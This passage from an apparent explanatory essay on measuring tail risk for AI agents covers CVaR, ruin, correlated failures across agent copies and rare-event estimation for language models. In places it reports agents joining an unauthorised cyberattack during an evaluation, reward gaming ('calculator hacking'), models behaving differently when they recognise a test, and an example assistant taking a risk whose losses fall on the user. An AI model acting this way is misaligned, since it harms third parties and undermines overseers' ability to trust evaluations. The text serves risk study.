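The results were much better in locomotion, where simulated bodies have to run without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC kept the worst-tenth cost within 25 in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. But a version that penalised the *average* predicted cost was also safe in every run on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. Some standard methods were also safe when trained with an average limit of 5 or 10 instead of 25, though each setting was tested only once.

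Their tentative explanation is that a policy's tail costs can be controlled if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. OQ-SAC's episodes were safe 100% of the time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, usually with a high return. On PointButton1, at most 7% of episodes were both safe and successful. Hazards in the navigation tasks may lie where the robot has to go, so any penalty on dangerous moves would also discourage useful ones. Raising the number of hazards in PointGoal1 from one to eight increased the worst-tenth cost from 41 to 177, while the return stayed near 27. With two hazards, however, the worst-tenth cost was 116 and the return was slightly negative, even though 94% of episodes were safe. Each of these settings had only one training run. All the successes were in locomotion tasks and all the failures were in navigation tasks, so some other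 difference between the two kinds of task could also explain the pattern.

I would therefore hesitate to treat the study as support for a tail term.

In the experiments, penalising expected loss was enough when safe success was common. Penalising rare, severe losses didn't help even when safe success was uncommon. These results give a stronger reason to measure such losses than to add them to the score.

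An ordinary average is also enough to show whether one policy in the 90-and-10 example is worse, provided it averages harm instead of the number of violations. If each violation is a scratch that costs $1 to repair, 100 scratches in one episode out of ten are exactly as bad as ten scratches in every episode. But if the robot's motor starts to burn out after 25 violations, each later violation might do ten times as much damage. The 90-and-10 policy would then have an average harm of 0.1 × (25 + 75 × 10) = 77.5, while a policy with ten violations in every episode would still have an average of 10.

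### Losses that end the game

Averages can also mislead when each result multiplies whatever is left. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) describe a gambler whose wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. On average, a round multiplies her wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But a head and a tail together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds her wealth typically shrinks by about 5% a round.

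If she starts with $1,000 and plays 100 rounds, her average result is about $131,500. If she gets 50 heads and 50 tails, she ends up with about $5. Her chance of finishing ahead is only about 14%, and a few extremely lucky sequences account for nearly all of the average.

She can do better by staking only part of her wealth. If she stakes a fraction f each round, a head and a tail together multiply her wealth by (1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f), which is highest when f is a quarter. Her wealth then typically grows by about 0.6% a round. If she stakes half, it typically stays where it started. J. L. Kelly published this way of sizing bets in 1956. As Ziemba (2016) explains in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Kelly's strategy maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it is a case of maximising expected utility.

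Logarithmic utility also distinguishes the two actions at the start of this section. For each gamble, the table shows the certain loss that an owner with this utility would consider equally bad.

| Owner's wealth | 20% chance of losing $100 | 0.1% chance of losing $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $20.00 | $20.20 |
| $30,000 | $20.03 | $32.94 |
| $21,000 | $20.04 | $63.84 |
| $20,100 | $20.04 | $106.31 |

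The rare loss is barely worse than the common one for a millionaire, but about five times as bad for someone left with $100 afterward. An owner with exactly $20,000 would refuse any chance of losing it, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. A tail term with a fixed η would apply the same penalty to all these owners, and adding it to logarithmic utility would count aversion to ruin twice.

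Peters and Adamou accept that the two approaches lead to the same choices here, but disagree with most economists about why. In their view, the way wealth grows determines which utility function to use. The function is logarithmic if gains and losses multiply wealth, and proportional to money if they add to it. On this view, if each of an agent's errors costs a firm $50, the firm has no reason to be more cautious than the average loss warrants. Peters and Murray Gell-Mann had acknowledged in an earlier paper, *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), that logarithmic utility is mathematically equivalent to their method when wealth multiplies.

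Economists treat logarithmic utility as one attitude to risk among many. Toda (2023) compares the two views in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, using an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and shares. To maximise growth, she puts a fraction (m − r)/σ² in shares, where m is their expected return, r is the safe return and σ² is the variance. Under a standard family of utility functions, the fraction is (m − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures her aversion to risk. The growth rule is the case γ = 1, and an investor with γ = 4 would hold a quarter as much in shares. Samuelson (1971) rejected the idea that a long enough series of bets makes the growth rule right for everyone, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*.

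*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) gives an example in which maximizing the average growth rate means picking an option that almost nobody would choose. A person with $10,000 must choose between two options, each lasting three rounds. Option A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving her with less than a cent. Each round, option B multiplies her wealth by ten with probability 0.9999 and otherwise destroys practically all of it. More than 99.9% of the time, option B leaves her with $10 million. Option A still has the higher average growth rate, because the logarithm gives B's near-total loss enormous weight. The chance of ruin under B becomes large only after thousands of rounds, so the weight that ruin deserves depends on how many rounds remain.

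An agent can account for the remaining rounds without a special utility function if it includes in the loss the value of what ruin would prevent. Suppose a $20,000 loss would close a firm that would otherwise complete 1,000 more jobs worth $70 each. The full loss is then $90,000, and a 0.1% chance of it has an expected loss of $90, compared with $20 for the chance of losing $100. The same applies to smaller irreversible harms, such as destroying the only copy of a record. This prevents every later use of the record, so L should include the value of those uses.

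*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of caution can arise without a separate penalty for risk. The agent maximises the sum of its expected rewards, but has to stop if its budget reaches zero. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with a small budget and many rounds left chooses the action most likely to keep it going, even if another action has a higher immediate reward.

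### Failures with a shared cause

Taking more bets makes the average result per bet more predictable but the total less predictable. For the action with a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000, the standard deviation of the total rises from about $630 for one action to about $20,000 for 1,000 independent ones. Samuelson disputed the argument, often made in defence of the plain average, that good and bad results balance out over many actions. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* recounts that he offered a colleague a favourable bet on a coin toss, and the colleague refused one bet but said he would gladly take 100. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson replied that a loss over a long series is improbable but would be very large if it happened.

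The total loss from many copies of an agent is far less predictable if their failures aren't independent. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000. The copies may fail independently, or they may share a flaw that makes them all fail at once.

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of no loss | 37% | 99.9% |
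| Chance of losing $200,000 or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average total loss in the worst 1% of cases | About $89,000 | $2 million |

Taken alone, each copy has the same expected loss ($20) and the same average loss in its worst 1% of cases ($2,000) in both columns. The expected-loss and tail terms in S(a) are therefore the same in both situations if the agent computes them for one copy at a time. To tell the two situations apart, the operator has to compute the tail for all the copies together.

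Even weak dependence between copies' failures can make the total loss much more variable. If one copy's failure raises the chance that any other given copy fails from 0.1% to 1.1%, the standard deviation of the total loss rises from about $20,000 to $66,000. Adding more copies doesn't remove this risk, because the part they share doesn't average out.

Many agents are likely to share flaws. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that only well-resourced developers can build the most advanced models, so most agents may end up running on a few similar models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of "monoculture collapse", where one unusual input makes every agent built on a model fail at once. The agents may then all give the same wrong answer, which looks like reliable agreement.

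Buying models from several companies may reduce correlated failures less than expected. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies agents in financial markets, finds that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this holds outside finance.

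Software written by models shows a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus of Knight and Leveson's experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. They used five coding agents and 23 models to produce 48 versions of the same program, and found that many of the versions had failures in common. Most of this evidence is about ordinary mistakes, because disasters are too rare to measure how often they coincide.

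Shared flaws also weaken checks. A second check would cut missed failures from 10% to 1% if its errors were independent of the first check's, but the rate may stay near 10% if both use the same model and have the same blind spots. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) raises this concern about an investment system with 21 agents that each build a portfolio by a different method. If they all run on one model, their apparent diversification could become "a single hidden bet". The paper recommends using several models and adding conventional optimisers that don't depend on a language model.

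Agents can also fail together because they influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and intended them to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them came into contact, and about 700 of these joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were coordinating, and many shared a problem because the evaluation had unintentionally given them tasks they couldn't complete. Multiplying their separate probabilities of joining would have ignored these links and made an attack by 700 agents look practically impossible.

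Expected utility handles shared causes well when applied to the total loss, but an agent that scores only its own action doesn't know the total. The total also isn't always worse than the sum of the individual losses. If the 1,000 copies belong to 1,000 unconnected owners, each owner has a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000 whether the copies fail together or independently, and no owner is worse off when the others lose at the same time.

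Failures that happen together do more harm when they affect the same person or use up the same resource. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the worry that a job applicant could be rejected everywhere because all the employers use the same model. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can try another, unless every employer makes the same mistake. A support team that can restore ten customers' records a day can easily handle one failure, but would need 100 days to handle 1,000.

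### Losses too large to absorb or compensate

A severe loss may exceed everything a firm owns, leaving others to bear the rest. Suppose a firm has $5,000, and its agent is considering an action with a 0.1% chance of destroying a customer's records worth $20,000. The customer could recover at most $5,000 from the firm, so the action has an expected loss of $5 for the firm and $15 for the customer. Another action has a 20% chance of causing a $100 loss, which the firm would pay in full, so the firm's expected loss is $20. A firm that counts only its own losses therefore prefers the action that risks the records, even though both actions have a total expected loss of $20.

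Jarne Ornia and colleagues show how an agent can come to reason like this firm. In their example, an assistant tries to satisfy a user, who leaves if the total satisfaction score falls to zero. The assistant can give a moderate answer, with an expected reward of 7, or a very detailed one, with an expected reward of 4.5 because it has a 5% chance of scoring −100. If the total score is only 10 and one round remains, the assistant can lose no more than 10 points, and the user bears any further harm. This limit raises the expected reward to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gives the detailed answer.

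Making the penalty for the worst outcome larger doesn't help in this example, because the assistant's calculation leaves out everything past 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead propose rewarding an alternative that can't lead to that outcome. A developer who controls how the agent computes its score can include the full loss, whoever bears it. In the firm's case, this restores the expected loss of the rare disaster to $20. If customers also can't absorb a $20,000 loss, a curved utility for their wealth raises that figure further. A tail term might also change the firm's choice, but it would be compensating for an incorrect loss figure.

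Some harms, such as death, can't be compensated at any price. One response is to assign them a very large loss and continue to use expected utility. Another is to hold that people have a claim not to be exposed to such harm for someone else's benefit, however large. A large enough benefit would always outweigh a penalty, so respecting this claim requires a risk budget that applies regardless of the benefit.

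### What belongs in a separate term

Hidden bad cases and the danger of ruin are mainly reasons to improve the utility scale. If L rises as steeply as the harm does, and includes lost future benefits and losses to other people, the expected-loss term already weights a rare disaster properly. A developer with such a scale should leave η at zero for these purposes. A developer with only dollar figures can use a tail term as a rough substitute, but it won't adjust to the wealth of whoever bears the loss. Losses that nobody can compensate are a reason to make the same improvements to the scale, and to add a ceiling if the people at risk have a claim to one.

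When failures can share a cause, even a perfect utility scale is not enough without information about the other copies. The operator can estimate the tail loss for the whole group and charge each action for its share. In the example with 1,000 copies, an equal share of the group's average loss in the worst 1% of cases is about $89 if failures are independent and $2,000 if all the copies fail together. With η set to 0.01, the charges are $0.89 and $20, even though each copy's own risk is identical. The difficult part is estimating how likely the copies are to fail together, since testing one copy at a time provides no evidence about it.

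## How is tail risk measured and estimated?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, is a convenient choice for the tail term in S(a). Developers can calculate it easily if they know the probability of every loss, but they usually don't, because an agent can work for months without causing the loss that matters most. They can provoke rare failures, extrapolate from milder ones or ask experts, but all of these methods rely on assumptions that developers can't test using a record without failures.

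### Quantiles, averages and worst cases

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds in at most a stated fraction of cases. In the folder example, deleting straight away costs something in 3% of cases and more than $50 in only 0.1%, so the VaR for the worst 1% is $50. It would still be $50 if the valuable records were worth $20 million, because VaR only marks where the worst 1% begins.

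CVaR averages everything beyond that point. The worst 1% of deletions consist of the 0.1% that destroy the records and another 0.9% that cause the ordinary error, so the average is

(0.001 × 20,000 + 0.009 × 50)/0.01 = $2,045

If the agent checks first, only 0.3% of cases are failures, and the other 0.7% in the worst 1% cost nothing:

(0.0001 × 20,000 + 0.0029 × 50 + 0.007 × 0)/0.01 = $214.50

If it asks the owner, the same calculation gives

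(0.00001 × 20,000 + 0.00029 × 50 + 0.0097 × 0)/0.01 = $21.45

For checking and asking, every failure fits inside the worst 1%, so the CVaR is just the expected loss divided by 0.01.

Papers label the tail fraction in opposite ways. For the worst 10% of outcomes, Tetteh and Fleming write CVaR with a subscript of 0.1, while Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use 0.9 in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*.

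A *spectral measure* is a weighted average of all losses that never gives a worse loss less weight than a milder one. CVaR is the special case that weights losses equally within the worst fraction q and ignores the rest. The sum of the two loss terms in S(a) is also a spectral measure, up to a constant factor. It gives each dollar lost a weight of λ, plus η/q if the loss is in the worst fraction. With λ = 1, η = 0.1 and q = 1%, losses in the worst 1% count 11 times as much as other losses.

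The *worst-case loss* is the largest possible loss, however improbable. The table shows these measures for the folder and which action scores highest when η is 0.1 and the other weights are 1.

| Tail measure T | Delete | Check first | Ask the owner | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, worst 1% | $50 | $0 | $0 | Check |
| CVaR, worst 10% | $214.50 | $21.45 | $2.15 | Check |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $2,045 | $214.50 | $21.45 | Check |
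| CVaR, worst 0.1% | $20,000 | $2,045 | $214.50 | Ask |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $2,045 | Decline |
| Worst-case loss | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Decline |

At the worst 1%, checking narrowly beats asking, 65.41 to 64.64. The folder is the same in every row. The best action changes mainly because a smaller q makes η/q larger, so a developer who changes q should reconsider η as well. But no choice of η makes the last two rows behave like the others. At the worst 0.01%, deleting and checking have the same tail loss, although checking makes the disaster ten times less likely. The worst-case loss is also unchanged by any precaution that makes a disaster rarer without ruling it out.

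An operator can also limit the probability of disaster, for example by allowing at most a 1-in-5,000 chance of losing more than $10,000. Deleting breaks this limit, but checking and asking do not. The limit is equivalent to requiring that the VaR for the worst 0.02% be at most $10,000, so it has the same defect as VaR. A loss of $20 million counts the same as a loss of $20,000.

### How to optimise CVaR

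Minimising CVaR looks awkward because the cases that make up the worst 1% change whenever the action does. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, avoid this problem with a formula that never has to identify those cases in advance:

CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/q }

For deleting the folder with q = 1%, the formula gives 0 + 21.45/0.01 = $2,145 at t = 0, 50 + (0.001 × 19,950)/0.01 = $2,045 at t = 50, and 100 + (0.001 × 19,900)/0.01 = $2,090 at t = 100. The minimum is at t = 50, which is the VaR.

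Raising t by a dollar adds a dollar to the first part and reduces the second by P(L > t)/q, so this lowers the total as long as more than a fraction q of cases have losses above t. The best t is therefore the VaR, and the second part is then the average amount by which losses in the worst fraction q of cases exceed it. This is how Rockafellar and Uryasev's technique calculates VaR while it optimises CVaR.

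To choose an action as well, one minimises over the action and t together. With n recorded or simulated cases, the quantity to minimise is

t + (1/(q·n)) · Σ max(Lᵢ(a) − t, 0)

If each loss is a convex function of the quantities being chosen, such as the amounts in a portfolio, the whole expression is convex too, so a search can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. If the losses are linear, a standard linear program can minimize the expression, with each maximum replaced by a new variable that must be at least zero and at least Lᵢ(a) − t.

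An agent with four options doesn't need the formula, because it can calculate a number for each option and compare them. The formula is useful for training a policy, although the guarantee against local minima no longer holds if the policy is a neural network. Training on a tail also requires many episodes. When q is 1%, about 99 episodes in 100 have losses below t and provide no direct information about how to reduce the worst losses.

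Another definition of CVaR is the average of the losses at or above the VaR. That works for smoothly distributed losses but not for the folder, where losses of $50 or more happen in 3% of cases and average $715. Averaging only the losses *above* $50 gives $20,000, which is also wrong. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* develops the theory for discrete losses like these, which also arise whenever someone estimates risk from a finite sample.

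### Coherence

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and calls a measure with all four *coherent*. Monotonicity means that an action that always loses at least as much as another is at least as risky. Translation invariance means that adding a guaranteed loss of $10 raises the risk by $10. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every loss doubles the risk. Subadditivity means that the risk of two actions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

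VaR isn't subadditive, which means the VaR of a combination of risks can exceed the sum of their individual VaRs. Suppose an agent makes two independent transfers, each with a 0.8% chance of losing $20,000. Each transfer's VaR for the worst 1% of outcomes is zero, because its chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one transfer loses money is about 1.6%, so the VaR of the pair is $20,000. An operator who checks each transfer separately against a VaR limit below $20,000 would approve both, even though the pair exceeds the limit. The CVaR for the worst 1% is $16,000 for each transfer and about $20,100 for the pair, which is less than the $32,000 sum.

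CVaR has all four properties, as do other spectral measures and the worst-case loss. But positive homogeneity isn't always desirable. A firm with $30,000 can survive a loss of $20,000 but not one of $40,000, so doubling the loss more than doubles the harm. Certainty equivalents under exponential utility don't have this property. A developer who uses CVaR has to include the extra harm in L itself.

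### What a clean record can rule out

All these calculations used known probabilities. When only past cases are available, the usual estimate of CVaR is the average of the worst ones. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, averaged the ten costliest of 100 episodes.

Suppose a developer who doesn't know the folder probabilities records 1,000 deletions and averages the ten worst. There is a 37% chance that none of the deletions destroyed valuable records, in which case the estimate is $50. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one did, which is the average number and gives the correct estimate of $2,045. Otherwise, two or more did, and the estimate is at least $4,040.

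Even a record with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate p. The chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of p ≈ 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if the true rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

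If a failure would cost $20,000, the expected loss could still be as high as $20 per deletion after 3,000 trials without a failure, and that would be enough to justify the $8 check. Showing that the expected loss is below $1 would take 60,000 trials without a failure.

Trials that aren't independent provide less evidence. If the 3,000 folders came from 30 servers, and all the folders on a server would succeed or fail together, the developer would effectively have 30 trials and an upper bound of about 9.5%.

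Companies with many users can collect far larger samples. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted how often the model misbehaved. The study aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at a rate of at least 0.003%. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate would take about 100,000 conversations with no misbehaviour of that kind.

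Williams and colleagues' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real environment, such as how tools behaved. A larger sample would not have corrected these errors, and the 3/n rule does not account for such differences because it assumes that trials and deployment have the same failure rate.

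### Making rare failures common

A developer can reduce the number of trials needed by sampling from a version of the system that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 1/10,000, and an altered version gives the same answer with probability 1/5. In 500 samples, the altered version produces it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 1/2,000, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000)/500 = 1/10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

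*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a model once per request can understate the risk of harmful responses. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave one answer to each. After 10,000 answers to each, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. The researchers created altered versions of five small models by shifting their internal activations, and used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

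The method requires access to the model's weights, and another language model judged which answers were harmful. Angell and colleagues also compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a probability much below 1 in 10,000. The estimates also depended heavily on how a request was worded. For one request, a paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from under one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when thousands of people make the same request in their own words.

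*Splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. An evaluator runs a model on many inputs, keeps the 10% with the most severe results, makes small changes to those inputs, and repeats the process. After four stages, results at least as severe as those remaining have a probability of about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) used splitting to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needed only the models' replies, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

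However, a tail probability depends on the distribution of inputs. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts by using a second language model to convert random numbers into words, and their estimates varied substantially depending on which second model they used. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as forecasts for real users.

Even with these methods, an estimator can return exactly zero, which removes the loss from S(a). Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied small-model outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for inputs leading to the rare output often found none and returned zero. Their method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted as equally bad. When underestimates counted as much worse, an older method did better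 because it tended to overestimate.

### Extrapolating from milder losses

Extreme value theory uses moderately large losses to estimate the probability of larger ones. Choose a high threshold t. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which losses exceed it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(L − t > x, given L > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches zero, the formula approaches exponential decay, in which very large losses are extremely rare. A higher ξ makes them much more common.

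Suppose 100 of 10,000 past actions cost more than $1,000, and the best fit has σ = $1,000 and ξ = 0.5. With 100 cases, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√100 = 0.15, so values from about 0.2 to 0.8 are consistent with the data. The table shows what these values of ξ imply for the worst 0.01% of actions, with σ fixed at $1,000.

| ξ | VaR, worst 0.01% | CVaR, worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $8,600 | $11,700 |
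| 0.5 | $19,000 | $39,000 |
| 0.8 | $49,500 | $249,000 |

The CVaR varies by a factor of more than 20, even though the fit used 100 large losses. Most agents' records have far fewer.

The theory also assumes that cases are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that severe losses come from the same process as moderate ones. This may be reasonable for the length of server outages, but it fails for the folder, where a $50 error and the destruction of valuable records have different causes. A thousand $50 errors would provide no information about how often a folder holds the only copy of something.

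*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to probabilities instead of losses. Each query has some probability p of producing a given bad behaviour, even if it didn't do so in testing. The method takes the ten queries with the highest p in a small test, fits a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extends the line to larger numbers of queries.

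For example, suppose the highest p is typically 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln p from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two-thirds of its value. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase multiplies −ln p by two-thirds again, so it predicts a highest p of about 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. This is impressive for behaviour that hardly appeared in testing, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50. An error of that size in the chance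 of a $20,000 loss could easily change whether deleting or checking ranks higher.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues applied their estimates to harmful answers in general. They accurately predicted the chance that the worst request would exceed various levels of risk, but only for about 2.3 times as many requests as they had tested. Neither study examined users who adapt their requests to the model.

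### When the average loss is infinite

If ξ is 1 or more, the generalised Pareto distribution has an infinite mean, so expected loss and CVaR are infinite, although VaR is still finite. The sample average does not converge as more losses are observed, because one new loss can exceed all the earlier ones combined.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that something similar happens in the economics of climate change. Suppose shocks to the logarithm of consumption follow a normal distribution whose variance is uncertain. Under standard assumptions, this uncertainty makes the tail of the overall distribution much heavier, and the probability of a shock falls only as a power of its size. Under the utility functions economists often use, the harm from a shock rises exponentially with its size, so the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, which makes the expected harm infinite.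 Taken literally, this means people should sacrifice almost everything they now have to avoid a small risk of catastrophe.

William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special conditions, including a utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck argued that placing a limit on the harm makes the answer finite, and that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify as much precaution as a heavy-tailed one. Weitzman accepted that a limit makes the answer finite, but he was concerned that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst puts the limit, about which there is little evidence.

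An agent's financial losses are limited, for example by the value of everything it can reach, but if the tail is heavy, the average loss still depends on that limit. With σ = $1,000 and ξ = 1, raising the limit on the excess loss from $1 million to $1 billion doubles the average excess, from about $6,900 to $13,800. With ξ = 2, the average rises from about $44,000 to $1.4 million. If a developer can't defend a particular limit, a ceiling on the probability of disaster is easier to justify than a CVaR penalty, despite its other faults. Restricting what the agent can access would help more, because it lowers the limit.

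### A guaranteed limit on CVaR

Conformal risk control limits an average loss. Chen and colleagues extend it to CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles. Their method generates several replies to each prompt and uses a scoring model to rate each one, for example for toxicity. For a calibration set of prompts, people rate the replies too. For each cutoff, the developer finds each prompt's worst human rating among the replies whose machine score is below the cutoff, and computes an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these worst ratings. The method picks the most permissive cutoff such that the bound is within the risk budget there and at every stricter cutoff. In use, the model generates replies until one scores below the cutoff, or declines to answer.

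The guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the choice of calibration data. Ordinary conformal risk control does not protect against an unrepresentative calibration set in this way. The guarantee still holds if the scoring model's scores differ greatly from people's, but the model writing the replies then has to generate more of them to find an acceptable one.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, limiting the CVaR for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of outcomes. The realised CVaR stayed within the limit each time. However, a toxicity classifier stood in for human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it was the scoring model. The guarantee for the method's main version is also only approximate in finite samples, and it fails if the prompts in use differ from those in the calibration set.

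Estimating the risk of rarer failures takes far more data. One of the paper's alternative versions has a guarantee that holds for any sample size n, but it assigns the largest possible loss to the worst √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of cases, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With the experiment's 6,000 calibration prompts and δ = 5%, that is about 1.75% of cases, so the bound for the worst 1% would be the largest possible loss regardless of the data. That bound becomes informative only above about 18,400 prompts, and the bound for the worst 0.1% only above about 1.8 million. Another version is tighter in the tail, but it doesn't provide information about losses that never occurred either.

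### What stress tests and experts add

A record without failures puts an upper bound on how often an agent is likely to fail, but it can't show how much harm a failure would do, what would cause it, or whether many copies would fail together. A stress test can reveal these things because it puts the agent in situations where failure is likely. By itself, it doesn't give the probability of failure in ordinary use, because the tester chose the situations.

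Combining the two kinds of evidence reduces the number of tests needed. The chance of failure from a known hazard is the chance of meeting the hazard times the chance of failing when it appears. Suppose 1% of folders hold the only copy of valuable records under a misleading name. A developer builds 300 such folders in a simulation, and the agent deletes none of them. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on these folders is at most 1%, so its chance of failing this way on an ordinary folder is at most 0.01%. Establishing the same bound with ordinary folders would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

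The saving depends on knowing the 1% figure and on building realistic folders. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The result also applies only to the hazard the developer thought of. Automated searches for failures can cover more hazards, but Jones and colleagues point out that they may find failures too rare to matter and miss others by searching in the wrong place.

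Experts can estimate how often a hazard occurs, how much it could cost, and which hazards a test has left out. Their estimates matter most when data are scarce. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a deletion destroys valuable records at 1 in 1,000, and gives that estimate the same weight as having seen one such loss in 1,000 deletions. Another puts it at 1 in 100,000, as if he had seen one in 100,000. After 3,000 deletions without a loss, her estimate falls to 1 in 4,000 and his only to 1 in 103,000. Her expected loss from destroyed records falls from $20 to $5, so with λ = 1 and no tail term she would now skip the $8 check, as he would. If she had given her original estimate the weight of ten losses in 10,000 deletions, it would fall only to 1 in 1,300, and she would still want the check.

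## How are the weights set, and whose attitude to risk do they express?

A weight in a risk-adjusted score is an exchange rate between benefit and risk. If λ is 2, the agent gives up two dollars of benefit to avoid one dollar of expected loss, and if η is 0.1, it gives up ten cents to lower the tail loss by a dollar. A developer can take these rates from prices, from people's choices, from measurements of an agent at different settings, or from a limit on risk. Every method involves a value judgement, and the people who build an agent, those who use it and those who suffer its mistakes may judge very differently.

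### Prices and choices

The simplest method is to measure everything in money. If the folder's owner earns $60 an hour and needs half an hour to answer a question, asking costs $30. If C is measured in hours, μ is $60 per hour.

Risks to life have no market price, but governments publish values for reducing them, based on what people would pay for a small reduction. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Several American agencies use somewhat higher figures. At $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance that a factory agent kills someone is an expected loss of $10. A check that catches 90% of these failures saves $9 on average, so it is just worthwhile if it costs $8. But the value applies to small risks spread over many people. It isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die,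 and it doesn't settle whether a firm may impose the risk on people who haven't accepted it.

A developer can also ask people to choose between gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. People made ten choices between a safer option, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average payoff takes the safer option four times and then switches. Someone who still takes it when the chance is 60% gives up 51 cents of average payoff for safety. Where a person switches therefore puts bounds on her weight. Between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition.

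Such results are hard to transfer to an agent, because estimates of the same person's caution vary with the method, the context and the stakes. The economist Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries that could pay more than a month's income, and found that the farmers became more cautious as the amounts grew. A weight estimated from choices about a few dollars may be much too low for a loss of $20,000.

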